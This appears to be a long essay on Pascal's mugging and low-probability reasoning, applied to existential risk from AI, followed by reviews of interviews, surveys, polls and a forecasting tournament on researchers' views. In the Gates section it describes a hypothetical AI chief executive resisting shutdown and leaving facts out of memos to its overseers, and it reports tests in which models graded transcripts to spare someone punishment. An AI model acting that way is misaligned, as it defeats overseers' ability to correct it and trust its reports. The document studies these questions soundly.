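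### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In a 1714 letter, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this idea and calls it Nicolausian discounting. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* recounts Monton's main argument. If a person could take the same gamble a vast number of times, her average result would come close to its expected value. But she has only one short life, so if she keeps accepting extreme long shots, she will almost certainly lose. Wilkinson thinks this is a fair point about decisions that affect only the person's own life, but replies that countless people make moral decisions, so some of their long shots will pay off. This reply works less well for human extinction, because nobody would be left to benefit from other people's successful gambles.

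A simple threshold also gives different answers depending on how finely someone describes the outcomes. Ten years of happy life could go in many slightly different ways, each less probable than the threshold, so a person who ignored each of them would ignore the ten years. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring only the most extreme outcomes at each end of the range, up to a fixed total probability. But the revised rule still has a strange jump at the threshold. Someone following it would prefer a chance of creating one life to a minutely smaller chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives, if the threshold lies between the two probabilities.

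Thresholds can also lead a group to ignore harm that it could easily prevent. Suppose everyone ignores chances below one in a million, and a fault in a common product gives each of eight billion people a one-in-ten-million chance of dying. Nobody would pay anything to fix the fault, although it will kill about 800 people.

### Lower priors for bigger claims

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a way to make probabilities fall as the stakes rise. Only a few people can ever have sole control over what happens to N others, so the chance that a randomly chosen person is one of them is at most a small number divided by N. If the mugger doubles the number of lives he offers to save, he halves the prior probability that anyone could save them by paying him. The expected value of paying then depends on the strength of his evidence, not on the number he names. This is better justified than lowering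 a probability merely to avoid an unwelcome decision, because it rests on how few people can have such control.

*Pascal's Muggle* shows a problem with this approach. A mugger offers to save 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ lives, and his listener refuses to believe him even after he opens a gap of blue fire in the sky. Her prior for his claim is so low that no experience could overcome it, since a brain malfunction would always be a more likely explanation. A few days later, a colleague shows her some simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy. She rejects those too, because they imply that people's descendants could use dark energy to create a similar number of lives, whose existence would depend on what people do now.

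The difficulty mostly disappears with less extreme numbers. *Pascal's Muggle* estimates that the reachable universe might support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that the prior probability of being among the hundred billion or so humans on whom all of it depends is about 10⁻⁶⁸. But 226 bits of evidence can overcome a prior that low, and human eyes send the brain about a million bits a second. Yudkowsky found Hanson's penalty unsatisfying, but could think of nothing better than combining it with a penalty for complexity.

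### Karnofsky's adjustment

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky gave a mathematical reason for his recommendation to limit the weight of shaky calculations in decisions. He begins by noting that most people would trust a restaurant's average of 4.75 stars from 200 reviews more than an average of 5 stars from three. The website BeerAdvocate accounts for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary ones to each beer, all at the site's average score of 3.66. The same formula would give the restaurant with three reviews a score of 3.97 and the one with 200 reviews a score of 4.70.

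Karnofsky treats estimates of how much good an action will do in the same way. Suppose that a person's experience gives her a prior for the value of an action in the shape of a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. She then hears an estimate x, whose error also follows a bell curve, centred on zero with standard deviation s. By Bayes' rule, her new expected value is an average of μ and x, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation):

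adjusted value = (μ/σ² + x/s²) / (1/σ² + 1/s²).

Suppose her prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that an action has a benefit of 10. If the claim's error has a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted value is 5. If the error has a standard deviation of 10, the adjusted value is (10/100)/(1 + 1/100), or about 0.1.

Karnofsky assumes that the error in a mugger's claim is about as large as the claim itself. A claimed benefit of X then shrinks to X/(X² + 1).

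| Claimed benefit, with an equally large error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |

On this view, a mugger who threatens a hundred people should get less attention than one who threatens a single person. Karnofsky contrasts this with the argument that an action claimed to have a benefit of X is worth at least 0.0001X, even if the claim is 99.99% likely to be completely wrong. The formula doesn't refute someone who has a 0.01% credence in a benefit of X, because it starts from a prior that rules out such a credence when X is large. With a bell curve of standard deviation 1, only about one action in 10²³ has a value of 10 or more. Suppose instead that one action in a thousand is worth a million, and the rest follow the same bell curve. An estimate of a million, with an error just as large, would then shrink to about 1,650 instead of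 one millionth. The adjustment is a good reason to distrust rough estimates, but its size depends heavily on how common very valuable actions are.

Karnofsky's prior is about how much good actions do, not how likely disasters are. Someone who accepts his method can give a catastrophe a 10% chance and still doubt that a particular charity will do anything to prevent it.

### The case for accepting the gamble

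Several philosophers think that every way of refusing the mugger leads to conclusions at least as hard to accept as paying him. Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on her deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. This seems a good trade, and so does the next, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, her ticket offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ happy years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

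People who think she should have kept her original ticket can say that at least one trade was bad, even though it offered vastly more life for a tiny drop in probability. Or they can say that every trade was an improvement but the last ticket was worse than the first, which means denying that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that reject one of the trades "timid" and theories that prefer the final ticket "reckless".

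Wilkinson recommends accepting fanaticism, which is nearly the same as recklessness. Fanaticism holds that for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, there is some finite benefit so large that having that probability of getting it is better than having the sure benefit. In his opening example, $2,000 can either buy bed nets that would certainly prevent one death from malaria, or fund speculative physics research that would almost certainly achieve nothing but has a tiny chance of one day making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Under fanaticism, the research is the better choice even if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

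Wilkinson imagines a woman who would rather save one life for certain than take a long shot at saving a vast number. She judges each option by the total value of the world's history, and is unsure how well people lived in the Indus Valley in the Bronze Age. If that uncertainty is wide enough and has a particular shape, adding it to both options gives the long shot at least as good a chance of reaching every possible total, and a better chance of reaching some. A principle much weaker than expected value theory then implies that she should prefer the long shot. Yet she knows that if she studied the Indus Valley enough to resolve her uncertainty, she would prefer saving the one life whatever she found. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism.

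Wilkinson's argument requires the person deciding to take seriously the possibility that history was extremely good or bad, and Wilkinson concedes that people may know enough about ancient Egypt to avoid the problem in that case. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) finds neither this argument nor a related one by Beckstead and Thomas persuasive, because the general principles behind them also conflict with fanaticism. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) argues on the other side that no theory can fully satisfy people's intuitions against long shots.

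Accepting long shots also has serious drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas show that, given some weak assumptions, anyone who does so must also prefer even the slightest chance of an infinite reward to any finite benefit, however large and certain. She will also value some gambles more than any of their possible payoffs. In the St Petersburg gamble, the payoff is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Every possible payoff is finite but the expected value is infinite, so whatever she won, she would trade it for another play.

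These theories disagree most about probabilities like one in 10²⁰. All of them can give great weight to a 1% chance, or even a one in 10,000 chance, of eight billion people dying, unless they set a very high probability threshold or a very low limit on how bad a loss can be.

### Is AI risk a Pascal's mugging?

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2024) that the worse a possible failure would be, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He accuses the journal *Nature* of forgetting this in a 2023 editorial that dismissed warnings about existential risk from AI as fearmongering.

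Price compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, while its engineers estimated the rate at about one in 100. Price suggests commercial aviation as a very rough guide to the highest acceptable risk for a technology that could kill everyone. Aviation has about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or about one accident per ten million flights.

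He admits that his principle could forbid almost anything if people claimed large enough disasters. He replies that decision-makers must rely on the expertise of those giving the warning, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are very far from tiny. This describes the debate fairly, since most reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave figures between 0.4% and 77% and the superforecasters gave 1%, though Thorstad gave one in five million.

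The claimed probabilities may be wrong, and other people's confidence in them isn't enough to refute someone who thinks the true risk is one in a billion. But she needs a good reason to be so sure. If she thinks there is even a one-in-1,000 chance that an estimate of 1% is about right, she must put the risk at one in 100,000 or so at least, whatever she would believe if the estimate were wrong.

Price also says that people who want to set the risk aside bear a heavier burden of proof than those who want to take it seriously. In examples he borrows from the philosopher Heather Douglas, emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. These are sensible rules for action, but they don't change what anyone should believe. A doctor can admit a patient with a 2% chance of a heart attack without believing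 the patient is having one. The aviation comparison also leaves out the benefits of AI. Among eight billion people, a one-in-ten-million risk amounts to 800 expected deaths, and a technology that cured a common disease could save many more. The figure makes more sense as a threshold for paying attention than as a reason to refuse the technology.

Yudkowsky, who coined the name "Pascal's mugging", also complains in *Pascal's Muggle* that people apply it to any high-stakes appeal, whether or not its probability is low. He repeats the point in a comment titled *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*. There he promises to distance his research institute, MIRI, from a recorded talk if it turned out to argue for no more than a one-in-2,000 chance that work on safe AI would save the world. He writes that he wouldn't take on a long-term project at such odds, though he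 sometimes avoids dangers that unlikely.

Even one in 2,000 is much higher than the probability of some risks that people sensibly guard against. The forum post *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* puts the chance of a planet-killing asteroid impact at between one in ten million and one in a million per century. With eight billion people alive, that is between 800 and 8,000 expected deaths, and most people are glad that astronomers watch for asteroids. The post argues that comparisons with Pascal's mugging are inappropriate for probabilities of one in a million or more, but leaves open whether different rules apply at one in 10⁶⁰.

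### Astronomical futures

Some arguments for working on AI risk are closer to the mugger's. GiveWell reported meeting many people who thought charities working to prevent extinction must be the best, because "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. Bostrom has suggested that, since humanity could thrive on Earth for another billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point could be worth a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. That implies about 10¹⁶ future lives, and a one-in-100-million chance of saving them all is equivalent to saving 100 million. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* criticises a more extreme version of this reasoning, in which a one-in-a-sextillion (10⁻²¹) chance of improving the future outweighs everything else. It warns that people reasoning about such tiny probabilities are more likely to confuse themselves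 than to learn anything.

David Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) questions the size of the future assumed in these calculations. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century, it will survive for four more centuries on average. Removing all the risk in this century, but none in later ones, would raise the average to five. With a constant risk of 0.1%, doing the same would raise the average from 999 centuries to 1,000, which is also a gain of one. So if the risk is constant, whether high or low, safety this century is worth at most one more century of human life, which is a great deal but not an astronomical amount.

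The gain is much larger if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in each later one, removing this century's risk raises humanity's average survival time from 8,000 centuries to 10,000. Anyone who relies on astronomical numbers of future people therefore has to defend the claim that humanity will become very safe if it survives the next century or so, which is separate from the claim that AI is dangerous now. An argument based on people already alive doesn't need the claim about later safety, because a 1% chance that everyone will die is 80 million expected deaths without counting future generations.

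The mugger's offer differs from a large project in which each person has only a tiny chance of making a difference. Suppose that 10,000 researchers could together lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. On average, each of them lowers it by one in a million. That number is small only because so many people share the work, and the project as a whole has a substantial chance of success. But even if all of the mugger's victims paid him, the chance that he would do what he promised would still be negligible. A donor can therefore ask how likely the whole effort is to succeed, and then whether her share is worth its cost.

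Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, points out that it is hard to find a rule that dismisses mainstream work on the long-term future without also dismissing seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. He still thinks it would be naive to put such work ahead of everything else if its chance of preventing extinction were one in a quadrillion. Petra Kosonen argues, according to a summary of her paper *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, that people can ignore very small probabilities, and so refuse the mugger, without giving up the view that the far future matters most.

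### Acting on something you don't believe

A person can think that a catastrophe won't happen and still have good reason to guard against it. Suppose the catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, and a fully effective precaution causes a loss of 1, in the same units. If p is her credence in the catastrophe, the precaution prevents an expected loss of 1,000p, so it is worth taking if p is above 0.1%. Anna gives the conclusion of the argument about AI a 2% chance, so she can truthfully say that she doesn't believe it. But at that credence the precaution prevents an expected loss of 20 and causes a loss of 1, so her disbelief alone doesn't justify doing nothing.

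Precautions seldom remove the whole risk. If a precaution removes a share e of it, the credence needed to justify the precaution is its cost divided by the product of e and the loss.

| Share of the risk removed | Credence needed |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.1% |
| Half | 0.2% |
| A tenth | 1% |
| A hundredth | 10% |

At a credence of 2%, Anna should accept a precaution that removes a tenth of the risk but reject one that removes only a hundredth. Someone who agrees with her about the risk could still oppose a policy she supports because he expects it to achieve less. Precautions can also cause harm. Slowing AI research, for example, might delay medical treatments or help a less careful developer take the lead. If a fully effective precaution had a 0.05% chance of causing some other loss of 1,000, the expected loss from taking it would rise from 1 to 1.5, and the credence needed to justify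 it would rise to 0.15%.

People often treat probabilities in this range as zero. Wilkinson cites a study in which many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and another in which subjects refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. He uses these results to cast doubt on intuitions against fanaticism, but misjudging a 1% chance doesn't show that people are wrong about one in 10¹⁰⁰. The studies are directly relevant, though, to someone who goes from "it probably won't happen" to "I needn't do anything about it". In the example, a person who rounds 1% down to zero turns down a precaution worth ten times its price.

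A low enough credence justifies refusing the precaution. At 0.05%, the fully effective precaution saves an expected 0.5 but costs 1. It may still be worth paying to find out more. Suppose a test that costs 0.1 would show for certain, and in time, whether the catastrophe was coming. If she bought the test and took the precaution only after a bad result, her expected total cost would be 0.1005, compared with an expected loss of 0.5 if she did nothing. Testing first would have the lowest expected cost at any credence between about 0.01% and 90%. The lower figure is a tenth of the credence that would justify the precaution without a test. Above 90%, she would do better to take the precaution without testing.

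## How AI researchers responded when shown the arguments

Vael Gates's *Interviews* reports how 97 AI researchers responded to the case for worrying about advanced AI, in conversations of 40 to 60 minutes in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Their median age was about 30, and 38 were PhD students. People who agree to such an interview may be more curious about the subject than their colleagues.

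### Two claims about a chief executive

Gates first asked researchers when, if ever, AI would be able to do every current human job, and then put two claims to them. One, the alignment claim, was that highly intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Engineers struggle to express goals like these mathematically, and may still struggle when systems are much more capable.

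The instrumental-incentives claim was that such systems will have reason to stop people from shutting them off or limiting them, and that this is also dangerous. The AI chief executive notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. If people must approve its plans based on a one-page memo, it can leave out anything that might make them refuse. It doesn't need a built-in wish to survive, because staying on helps it reach its other goals.

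| Response | Alignment | Instrumental incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Called the claim valid at some point | 55 | 55 |
| Answered but never called it valid | 40 | 36 |
| No usable answer | 2 | 6 |
| Called it invalid at some point | 58 | 51 |

Among those who answered, 58% called the alignment claim valid and 60% called the instrumental claim valid. These figures include people who also called the claim invalid in the same conversation, at least 18 for the alignment claim and at least 15 for the instrumental claim. At most 39% called the alignment claim valid without ever calling it invalid, and at most 44% did so for the instrumental claim. One person did most of the transcript coding, and nobody checked all of it, so small differences mean little.

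"Valid" here means that a researcher found a claim plausible, which is a looser meaning than in logic. Most objections were doubts about a premise. Some researchers expected ordinary AI development to solve alignment, or testing to catch problems before anyone used a system. The most common objections to the instrumental claim were that designers would choose objectives that avoid the problem, or that humans or other AI systems would monitor the AI. Others pointed out that humans have alignment problems too, and took this to suggest a limit on how bad the AI version could be.

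The objection that alignment needn't be perfect is different, because those who raise it accept the first half of the claim but deny that danger follows. It is a fair reply to Gates's wording, which covers harmless slips as well as disasters, as does the weak sense of "misaligned".

About 75% of the researchers said at some point that AI with these general abilities would arrive, and those who did were more likely to accept both claims. The claims are about what highly intelligent systems would do if they existed, so a person could accept them and still think nobody will ever build one. But the researchers seem to have judged the claims together with the prediction that such AI would arrive. Nine of the 30 who said at some point that it would never arrive also estimated when it might.

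### What the interviews changed

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take a new action at work. The people who said "valid" did not lead on both measures, as they should have if calling a claim valid meant coming to believe it and then acting on it.

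| Judgment in the interview | Lasting effect on beliefs | New action at work |
|---|---|---|
| Called the alignment claim valid (47 people) | 45% | 19% |
| Everyone else (35) | 60% | 9% |
| Called the instrumental claim valid (46) | 54% | 11% |
| Everyone else (36) | 47% | 19% |

Samples this small could produce all of these differences by chance, and the two claims point in opposite directions. Someone who already agreed with a claim had less to learn from hearing it, while someone unconvinced may have heard an idea worth remembering. The question also didn't cover which belief had changed, by how much or in which direction, so a researcher who became more confident that AI is safe could truthfully have answered yes. Because Gates had no comparison group, nobody knows how many would have said the same after an hour's conversation about something else.

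Of the 58 researchers who answered when asked during the interview whether they had changed their mind about something, 24 said they had. That share is probably too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unmoved or frustrated. Those who said they had changed their mind were more likely to report a lasting effect months later.

Agreement was even less related to willingness to work on the problem. Among the 50 people who gave usable answers on both the alignment claim and alignment research, 32% of those who called the claim valid were interested in such research or already doing it, compared with 31% of the rest. Some of those who weren't interested said it wasn't their problem, or that they would need to see examples in current systems first. Of the 13 who expressed interest, 11 replied to the later email, and none had done anything new at work. All 12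 people who had taken a new action had either said no to alignment research or given no answer about it. Perhaps they made smaller changes within their own fields, which a question about switching to alignment research would not measure.

### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Doubters may not know the arguments well. Severin Field tested this idea in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract gives 78%). Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. About 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The abstract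 understates their knowledge by saying that only 21% had heard of the term.

In the same survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned, at least a fifth of respondents held both views. The views are consistent, because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want competent people to look into it. The 77% therefore can't be taken as the share who expect a catastrophe, or even think one fairly likely.

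Field sorts the answers into two outlooks. Some respondents see AI as a tool that has no goals of its own and that people can always turn off, while others see it as an agent that will come to seek self-preservation and control. The first group knew less of the safety literature, and Field suggests that some scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

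The correlations are too weak to support much of that explanation. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that people overstate the risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Selection could produce nearly all of this correlation. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and most of them came from a single safety fellowship. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. If these few people know the term well, the whole sample would show a correlation of roughly −0.2 even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's opinion.

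Only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and those already interested in AI safety had more reason to do so. That could have inflated the 77%.

Causation may also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read the safety literature than people who find the worry silly. Field took the terms in the test from reviews of that literature, so knowing them partly reflects interest in it. Respondents could also be familiar with an idea without knowing the term for it. Of the respondents, 51% expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, so at least 14% expected this while knowing next to nothing about the term for it.

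Field included a small experiment that could help separate these explanations. Each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random: the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy on the dangers of new technologies in general, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future, or a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly after reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, reading about alignment should have moved people more than the magazine article did. But only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 per text, which is enough to detect a large effect but not a modest one. Five minutes of reading is also too little to make someone familiar with a subject.

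Unfamiliarity probably explains some low concern, though nobody has shown that it explains much. This is consistent with Gates's data, in which three-quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, and having heard of it was only weakly associated with calling the alignment claim valid.

### Which arguments moved people

People who reject one argument for existential risk from AI may accept another. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, by AI Impacts, gives premises and counterarguments for each. AI Impacts, a research group better known for its large surveys of AI researchers, also tried the arguments on members of the American public. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes this as a small and scrappy poll of about 570 people over four rounds, with 500 in the main round. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity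 "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered", read one argument, and estimated it again.

| Argument | Main claim | How far it raised estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | AI may give some people the power to create futures that others would find catastrophic | Most |
| Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up and spread other dangerous technologies | Most |
| Loss of control via speed | Events may move too fast for people to steer | Most |
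| Second species | AI will dominate humans as humans dominate other animals | Middling |
| Competent non-aligned agents | Capable AI agents with bad goals will gain power | Middling |
| Loss of control via inferiority | People will hand most decisions to AI because it decides better | Middling |
| Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how the systems work, so they are more likely to go wrong | Little |
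| Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition that harms everyone | Little |
| Large impacts | AI will change a great deal, and large changes bring large risks | Little |
| Expert opinion | Informed groups often put the risk at between 0.4% and 5% | Least |

The three arguments that did best are about people misusing power or losing control of events. Arguments about hostile or indifferent machines did less well, although they are closer to the claims that Gates and Carlsmith examined. Someone unpersuaded by arguments about power-seeking AI may therefore still take the danger seriously for another reason. Similarly, 17 of Gates's interviewees raised misuse as their greater concern.

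None of the arguments changed people's estimates much. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it, and the average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. AI Impacts also included a control, a passage that claimed to show a threat to humanity but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It did poorly at raising estimates, but readers rated it the third most compelling argument, so a "compelling" rating in this poll is nearly useless as a measure of belief.

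Listing counterarguments under each argument reversed the result. In the first round, which included them, 21 people lowered their estimate and seven raised it, often while calling the argument fairly compelling. Reports of such polls should say whether participants saw counterarguments.

Expert opinion may have done worst because readers moved towards the experts' figures, as a commenter on the poll suggested. That would be sensible, and for most readers it meant moving down, since the median person started at 11% and the passage gave figures of up to 5%. Expert opinion also came last among users of the forum LessWrong who voted on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, but their complaints were different. One argued that AI experts had a terrible record on this subject, having mostly dismissed the prospect of AGI. Another pointed out that the experts can't have persuaded themselves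 by citing expert opinion, so whatever did persuade them must be better evidence.

AI Impacts notes that many of the ten arguments describe the same route to the same disaster in different terms, so they can't count as ten independent pieces of evidence. A reader can also accept the general case but reject its urgency. *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, a reply by an AI researcher, calls the risk "absolutely real" but distant enough that work on both capabilities and safety should simply continue.

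In the pilot study *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, about 28 machine-learning researchers rated eight introductions to AI safety on how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each. Jacob Steinhardt's *More is Different for AI*, aimed at other machine-learning researchers, came first, and a talk by Carlsmith on the argument behind the six-premise estimate came last. The researchers complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence. The ratings don't show which texts changed anyone's credence. One commenter noted that the two least popular pieces may also have been the most direct about existential risk, in which case readers may have rated them low because of their conclusion rather than the quality of their arguments.

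### Readers who reject near-certainty

A much better-informed audience reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. Several reviewers already took the danger seriously, accepted a good part of the case, and can say exactly where they stop agreeing.

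Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, is sympathetic to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* if it means that superintelligence built with today's techniques, in a world like today's, would be fatal. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris (2025) objects that Yudkowsky and Soares slide from this to the unqualified claim. The world may look very different by the time anyone builds superintelligence. Fairly powerful AI may have been available for a while, and researchers may have had years of practice with systems that misbehave. The unqualified claim requires the further premise that none of these differences would change the outcome. Shlegeris rejects that premise and complains that Yudkowsky and Soares say almost nothing to defend it.

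Clara Collier, who also worries about superintelligence, questions the claim that humanity will get only one attempt at aligning it. In her review *More Was Possible* (2025), she argues that this claim depends on a sudden jump from subhuman to superhuman ability. If progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, people can learn from earlier systems and will have more than one chance. Yudkowsky answered an earlier version of the review by denying that his arguments depend on a fast jump. Collier replies that without some radical break, it is very hard to believe either that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail.

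The philosopher Will MacAskill disagrees with the book about remedies. In a comment on Rob Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he describes the risk of an AI takeover as "high, but not extremely high", somewhere from 1% to 40%, and favours pursuing many partial safeguards at once. He sees no reason to be confident that all such work, including work done with the help of advanced AI, will be insufficient without a global moratorium.

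These three objections overlap heavily. Each reviewer doubts the premise that what people learn and do before superintelligence arrives will make too little difference. Like Anna, they can name the premise they doubt, but naming it does not bring their estimate of the risk anywhere near zero. A reader who sees only a 30% chance that nothing learned along the way will help, and a 90% chance of disaster in that case, still has to put the overall risk at 27% or more.

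Defenders of the book think the reviewers are too hopeful about that premise. A commenter on Shlegeris's review accepted the book's comparison of alignment research with alchemy, and said that hoping for AI assistance was like hoping to go from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years. Shlegeris doesn't claim the opportunities are sure to work. He would have endorsed a book arguing that survival is very uncertain and that companies are not on track to justify confidence in their systems.

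Reviewers also disagree about the steps before that one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people ended up wanting many other things. They argue that training may likewise give an AI goals its designers never chose. Shlegeris thought this part was excellent, even though the book leaves out some differences between the two. Max Harms, who works at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, agrees with MacAskill in *Max Harms's Shortform* that the analogy is informative but of limited value.

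Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objects at an even earlier step, arguing that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. The reviewer later added some evidence against this objection. In tests that Anthropic reported, models graded transcripts positively about 74% of the time when a negative grade would get the transcript's author "punished", but only 3% of the time when a positive grade would get the author punished. This looks like a preference that overrides the task, but reluctance to see someone punished is very different from wanting power, and the models could have picked it up from human writing.

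The statement "I'm not persuaded by the book" turned out to be a poor guide to how likely a reviewer thought AI takeover was. Bensinger took MacAskill's review to mean that he was broadly content with how things were going. The review had called the risk of AI takeover "enormously important", but Bensinger thought this might be a polite way of giving it one chance in 10,000. Shlegeris, who knew MacAskill's views better, thought his estimate was perhaps 5%, which is 500 times as high. MacAskill could have prevented the confusion by giving a probability in the review.

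### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks and watched the same systems improve. Hinton and Bengio now argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, but Field notes that LeCun considers the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe effectively zero.

Hinton mostly credits observed progress for his change of mind. When he left Google in May 2023, he told *The New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. Large language models had surprised him with how much they could do. He also had a newer argument, based on hardware, that digital minds might be better learners than biological ones, because many copies of the same model can learn from different data and then pool what they have learned, which human brains can't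 do. He expects such systems to be dangerous because gaining control helps with almost any goal, the same argument Gates had put to researchers a year earlier.

Bengio gives a similar account, in which progress in AI gave him a reason to study the arguments. The abilities of ChatGPT and its successors led him to cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from decades or longer to between 5 and 20 years. In an August 2023 blog post, he wrote that he had then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make such a system controllable.

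LeCun argues that language models are not close to human-level intelligence because they lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, and real abilities to reason and plan. So the chatbots that alarmed Hinton and Bengio gave him little reason to expect dangerous AI soon. He also rejects a premise of the argument itself, saying that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate and that engineers will build AI systems with objectives and guardrails that keep them under control.

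Progress since then bears much more on LeCun's doubts about AI reasoning than on his views about power-seeking and guardrails. The AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, is hard to reconcile with the view that systems descended from chatbots can't really reason. It provides little evidence about whether they understand the physical world, and even less about whether a more capable system would seek power or whether guardrails would hold. LeCun could give up his doubts about reasoning entirely and still consider catastrophe unlikely, if he has good grounds for trusting the guardrails.

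Three famous people's retrospective accounts of their own reasons are weak evidence about what moves researchers in general. But they do show how progress in AI can raise a person's credence in the conclusion of an argument she has known for years, without changing her opinion of the argument. Suppose she has long thought that if superhuman AI arrives within 20 years, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and she ignores later dates. While she gives such an early arrival a 10% chance, her credence in catastrophe by this route is 2%. If new systems persuade her that early arrival has a 60% chance, her credence rises to 12%.

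## Forecasters and experts who debated AI risk for months

An hour's interview or five minutes of reading may be too little to change anyone's mind about the end of the world. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a four-month Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It paid 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related dangers both to be accurate and to persuade one another.

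### Prizes for persuasion

The tournament ran from June to October in four stages. Participants first made forecasts in private. In the later stages, they discussed one another's reasoning in teams and revised their forecasts, and each team wrote up its members' main arguments.

A normal forecasting contest pays the people whose predictions turn out to be right, but this can't work for human extinction because no one would be alive to receive the prize. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which Hadshar describes. Each person also guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those with the most accurate guesses scored highest. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash.

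| Median estimate | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |

Extinction here includes the human population falling below 5,000. The experts' estimate is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only eight times for 2100, which suggests that the two groups disagree partly about when the danger will come.

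People who scored well on reciprocal scoring tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, gave a median 0.24% chance of extinction by 2100. Superforecasters scored better than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. As Hadshar points out, they are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. So their scores are weak evidence that the lower numbers are right.

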